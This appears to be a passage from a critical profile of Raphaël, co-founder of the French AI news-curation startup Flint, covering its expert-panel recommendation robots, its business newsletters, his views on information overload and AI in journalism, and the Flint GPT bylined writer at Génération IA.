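Raphaël and the engineer Thomas Mahier launched Flint in 2017, using technology from Trendsboard, his trend-detection company for newsrooms. Flint sent readers a newsletter of articles from around the web, chosen mostly by software.

According to Génération IA, Mahier trained at the engineering school INSA Lyon and worked on classifying and ranking information at Wikio Labs before he became Flint's chief technology officer. Raphaël's title was "Chief Robot Officer", and his biography at The Audiencers calls him an "éleveur de robots" (a breeder of robots). The robots were computer programs with names and cartoon faces.

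### How Flint chose articles

The fullest outside description of Flint comes from Outils froids, a French blog about tools for finding and monitoring information. Its author had been using Flint for about a year when he reviewed it on 9 May, apparently in 2018. New subscribers picked one or more of four robots that selected articles by subject: Flint for general news, Gordon for technology and finance, Yolo for the environment and biotechnology, and Jeff for changes in the media. Each robot had a profile naming the people who had trained it.

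Flint says it narrowed down what was on the web by using algorithms to analyse the behaviour of a panel of 22,000 experts across several million items. (This description is undated, but it quotes a user who mentions Covid-19, so it must be from 2020 or later.) Flint's sales page *Smart newsletters for smart businesses* adds that the company identified the experts by profession and field, then used machine learning to predict the best articles on a subject. A machine learning program finds patterns in past examples, here presumably articles that experts in a field had shared or ignored, and applies them to new cases. Flint doesn't specify which behaviour it counted, but links posted on social networks would have been the easiest to collect.

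Readers then adjusted the selection using "like" and "dislike" buttons on each article in the newsletter. The buttons led to a "training room", a page where readers could rate articles. They were easy to misuse, because a reader who clicked "dislike" to express disapproval of the news would have received fewer stories of that kind. The reviewer at Outils froids, for example, disliked the news that an Egyptian blogger had been arrested for promoting atheism, but clicked "like" because he wanted more such stories.

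The method resembles Le Post's use of trusted amateurs to find links. Flint could draw on thousands of people without an editor having to read everything they found. But an educated minority, much like the "small elite" Raphaël had once worried about, had the main say in what everyone else read. That's a reasonable way to find reliable information, but a worse way to hear from people the press usually ignores.

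Expert attention is a decent guide to quality, but it can't establish whether a story is true. Flint promised that its AI "protects you from fake news", which its method couldn't guarantee. The method would probably have filtered out a hoax that the experts ignored, but an error that many of them shared would have scored well. People also share articles to criticise them, and a program that only counts links would treat those shares as endorsements.

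The panel also had far fewer experts on each subject than its total size suggests. The sales page claimed 21,000 experts and the business service offered about 40 subjects, an average of around 500 experts per subject, or more if one person might count towards several. On a narrow subject such as hydrogen, a few dozen active people could have determined much of the selection.

Users disagreed about the results. The reviewer found Flint very effective and clicked on at least one article almost every day, though he kept a feed reader as his main tool and thought of Flint as a kind of radar. A legal documentalist who commented under the review was unconvinced after a long session in the training room and a three-week test on law, open data and AI. He gave Flint two out of five for its sources, two for relevance and one for unexpected discoveries. He wrote that the same titles came up too often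 and that few ordinary users would spend more than a week "educating" an AI.

Raphaël replied to him in the comments that Flint was deliberately generalist, to keep it simple and to get users out of their filter bubble, the narrow range of content people see when software keeps matching their past choices. He wasn't sure it would work for everyone. This explains the low mark for relevance to a lawyer's interests, but not the low mark for discovery, since a generalist service should be good at surprising people. Still, it was one user's test in a difficult field. He mentioned that legal publishers and the main free legal sites had no RSS feeds, which let software collect new articles automatically, so Flint may not have had much to choose from.

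### From free newsletters to a business service

Raphaël also offered the documentalist access to Flint's "school of robots", a paid service the company was about to open. Subscribers would adopt a robot, specialise it in their own subject and benefit from the training other members had done. The company hoped this would produce a shared standard of quality for information.

Flint later sold a similar service to companies. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees could buy a newsletter in their own colours for €125 a month before tax, with up to 1,000 recipients and ten robots. A larger package, reduced from €250 to €190, allowed three newsletters and 5,000 recipients. The customer chose the topics, and the robots filled the newsletter each week. One of the customer's employees could then edit the selection and add other content before the newsletter reached readers, and could mark good articles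 on a training platform to improve later choices.

The sales page claims that Flint "replaces 4 hours of human standby time", which must be a literal translation of *veille*, the French word for monitoring the news in a field. The page does not give a period for the four hours. If it means four hours a week, the cheaper package would cost about €7 for each hour saved, less than the French minimum wage. But the customer would still spend some of that time checking the selection, and Flint gives no measurements to support the claim.

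Its one case study is a newsletter for #JamaisSansElles, an association that campaigns for gender equality. Flint and the association trained a robot called ELLA, which Flint describes as selecting only articles about equality "without sexist bias". There is no account of how anyone tested this. Thinkers360 lists Raphaël, Flint's co-founder, as a "funding member" of #JamaisSansElles, presumably meaning a founding member, so the newsletter is weaker evidence of demand than work for an unconnected customer would have been.

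Flint claimed 20,000 users, slightly fewer than the number of experts on its panel. That is a respectable audience for a specialist newsletter, though small compared with Le Post's. The company does not publish how many users paid.

Flint's situation in 2026 is unclear. Its business page was still online in June of that year, but the text was probably written around 2021 or 2022. Flint had almost the same text up in May 2024, and the topics on offer include the metaverse and start-ups selling NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), with no separate entry for generative AI. The page therefore doesn't show that the company was still finding customers for the service in 2026. The clearest sign of newer work is Génération IA, the publication in which Flint also uses AI to write.

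### Advocate for AI

Raphaël also promoted AI outside the company by helping to found Hub France IA in 2017. OECD's *Benoit Bergeret*, a biography of another founder, describes it as an industry non-profit that aims to help the AI sector in France and Europe. WAN-IFRA calls Raphaël a co-founder, while Thinkers360 again uses "funding-member". Thinkers360's description is probably closer to his role, because an association of this kind can have many founding members. Neither biography of Raphaël mentions what he did there afterwards.

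Thinkers360 also lists him as a "sponsor" of Microsoft's AI school in France in 2018. He may have been a *parrain*, a public figure who lends a class his name and support, since a small start-up would be unlikely to fund a Microsoft programme.

These roles and Flint itself gave him a stake in AI's success, but he harshly criticised some uses of AI. On 6 March 2019 the business site FrenchWeb published an interview with him under a title that translates as "Social-network algorithms are information delinquents". An editor may have sharpened the wording, but Raphaël made much the same complaint a few years later.

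### Information overload and the case for "another machine"

Raphaël set out his case for Flint at some length in *The more chaos there is, the more we need technological tools*, an interview by Emma Alcaraz for MediaConnect. Her introduction refers to technology trends "anticipated for 2022", which dates the interview to about the end of 2021 or early 2022. It therefore almost certainly predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

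Raphaël said the internet had produced a wealth of content. Search engines brought out rarely heard voices, and new tools let users publish still more, until the abundance turned into noise. He said too much information stops people from thinking: "the more information we have, the less we know." In his view, it also triggers cognitive biases, especially confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. People then become easier to misinform, more stressed and less trusting of the media.

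Raphaël compared the solution to Alan Turing's work in the Second World War. Germany's Enigma machine produced a code nobody could read, so Turing built another machine to break it. He argued that journalists and readers likewise needed new machines to counter the one disrupting information. He said Flint used "virtuous recommendation algorithms", whereas social networks put emotional content ahead of useful content.

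Parts of this are convincing. Nobody can read millions of articles, so anyone who wants to use more than a few familiar sources needs some way to sort them. Flint's *Algorithmes, intelligence artificielle* cites the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who similarly explains the spread of algorithms by the growth of data and compares algorithms to maps and compasses. It also seems plausible that people with too much to read fall back on what they know.

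Raphaël's statement that "the more information we have, the less we know" can't be true in general, because it would mean that people who read nothing know the most. He presumably meant that more information does harm beyond some point, but he gave no evidence of where that point lies. Confirmation bias doesn't depend on overload either, since someone with only two newspapers to choose from can pick the one that agrees with him.

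The step from "technology caused this" to "technology can fix it" is weaker. In Raphaël's own account, search engines were meant to help people find their way through the abundance, but they ended up adding to it. Another machine might do the same. Its effect depends on what its designers make it select for and who pays them, and calling it "virtuous" doesn't settle either question.

The comparison with Enigma is also unhelpful, because the codebreakers knew they had succeeded when the result was readable German. The history is loose too, since the bombe, the machine Turing designed against Enigma, could only test possible settings of the cipher and was not a computer in the modern sense. A spam filter would be a fairer example of software repairing a problem that software made worse, but it works largely because people agree on what counts as spam, and they agree much less about which news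 is worth reading.

Flint had a better answer in its business model. In Flint's *Réseaux sociaux et modération, quel est le souci ?*, an explainer by Tanguy Oudoire, the economist Joëlle Toledano argues that social networks want people to stay longer because this raises the company's share price. Oudoire adds that their algorithms therefore favour the most divisive content. A company that charges for a newsletter has less reason to keep anyone scrolling, and a newsletter ends. But that advantage comes from charging readers and from the format, and an editor could do the same without any AI.

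Personalisation might even make confirmation bias worse. If overloaded readers prefer articles that confirm what they already believe, they will "like" those articles, and software that follows their "likes" will send them more. Raphaël tried to prevent this by keeping Flint generalist. The reviewer at Outils froids still wondered how far an AI could surprise him with articles outside his declared tastes, and the documentalist's mark of one out of five for discovery suggests that the problem affected at least some users.

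Flint's own explainers describe other ways to protect attention. *Quand “nourrir” le cerveau menace l’attention* reports proposals from two members of France's national digital council, Anne Alombert and Olga Kokshagina, including media education, a stronger right to disconnect and a right to know how platforms capture attention. The neuroscientist Jean-Philippe Lachaux recommends treating information like food, with a varied diet in limited quantities, and has designed classroom exercises to help children control their attention. Flint's newsletter could be part of such a diet, but none of these measures requires a recommendation algorithm.

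The explainer on algorithms goes further, passing on an objection from the legal scholar Julia Powles and the privacy specialist Helen Nissenbaum that debates about correcting biased algorithms leave out the option of not using them. They were concerned with uses such as policing and justice, where the stakes are much higher than in a newsletter. But the same question applies to Raphaël's argument, because he went straight from bad algorithms to good ones without considering whether human editors could have done the job. Flint deserves credit for publishing arguments against its own trade, though the explainers on algorithms and attention are unsigned and so can't be read as Raphaël's own second thoughts.

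By 2022, Raphaël was describing the tools that let people publish more as a source of noise. This was also in tension with his earlier work at Le Post, where he had encouraged members to publish hundreds of articles a day. He did not discuss this with MediaConnect. He may have seen no contradiction, since Le Post's journalists also sorted what came in, but his emphasis had moved from getting more people to write to helping them cope with what others had written.

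### AI "not great at telling the truth"

Raphaël told MediaConnect that AI would "clearly" become indispensable to journalists. It could already transcribe interviews, pull out a quotation or headline, and write routine articles from data such as football scores and election results. He cited the Argentine newspaper La Nación, which tracked the progress of a government energy programme by using machine learning to find solar parks under construction in more satellite images than a reporter could easily have searched by eye.

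He was more sceptical about AI as a writer. He said it could produce poems, dialogue and summaries, and worked well for some "disposable" content such as personal development, but was "not great at telling the truth". In his view, it did not replace journalism in gathering information or creating stories. He saw it as an assistant that would take over tasks a machine could do and leave journalists more time for quality.

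He also recommended AI for fact-checking and confirming information, which seems to conflict with the claim that the technology struggles with the truth. The two claims are consistent if he was thinking of different uses. A program can flag an anomaly in an image for a journalist to check, but a program that writes fluent text may give readers false information that nobody has checked. He didn't draw that distinction himself. His judgement was about the systems of early 2022, so it would be unfair to treat it as his opinion of later ones.

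He was just as frank about his own profession, saying that journalists report events as they unfold, with a method much more fragile than that of scientists. He said they have confirmation biases too, and that some lack the scientific and statistical knowledge to investigate a more complex world. He wanted them to get technical training along with the tools. But he called himself "rather optimistic" about journalism, because disinformation had made it more necessary than ever.

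### Génération IA and Flint GPT

In the publication Génération IA, Flint moved from choosing articles to generating them. The publication's writers page lists Raphaël, Mahier and Flint GPT, a generative AI system that the Flint team built. Flint GPT consists of several "editorial agents", programs that each handle part of an editorial task. Together they process and analyse information, draw out "interesting and neutral" reflections, find sources for the arguments and add a distinctive style. Humans supervise the work.

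How well that supervision protects readers depends on when it happens. An editor who checks every source before publication can catch an invented fact. An editor who only writes the instructions and responds to complaints is moderating after publication, as at Le Post. Génération IA's description would fit either arrangement. Asking the software to find its own sources is sensible, but a reference helps only if someone opens it and checks that it supports the claim.

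Listing the system as a separate writer at least shows readers that it contributes. Its byline can work like the "La Rédaction" signature at Quelcandidat.com, as long as the humans don't put their names on its drafts. The separate byline also means that an article signed "Flint GPT" is not a statement of Raphaël's views, even though his company built the system.

This was a considerable change of practice for Raphaël, who had said that AI did not replace journalists in creating stories. His views had not necessarily changed, because he had already described AI as an assistant that could start a piece of writing, and Flint GPT still has human supervisors, but assistants are not usually listed as authors. He may have made the decision because he came to trust AI more with facts after 2022, or because he wanted to show readers of a publication about AI what the technology could do.

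Raphaël's detailed comments to MediaConnect predate the widespread use of generative AI and are almost entirely about news. We have no dated statement from him since 2023 on work, education, AI agents or regulation, and none from any period on superintelligence, catastrophic risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).
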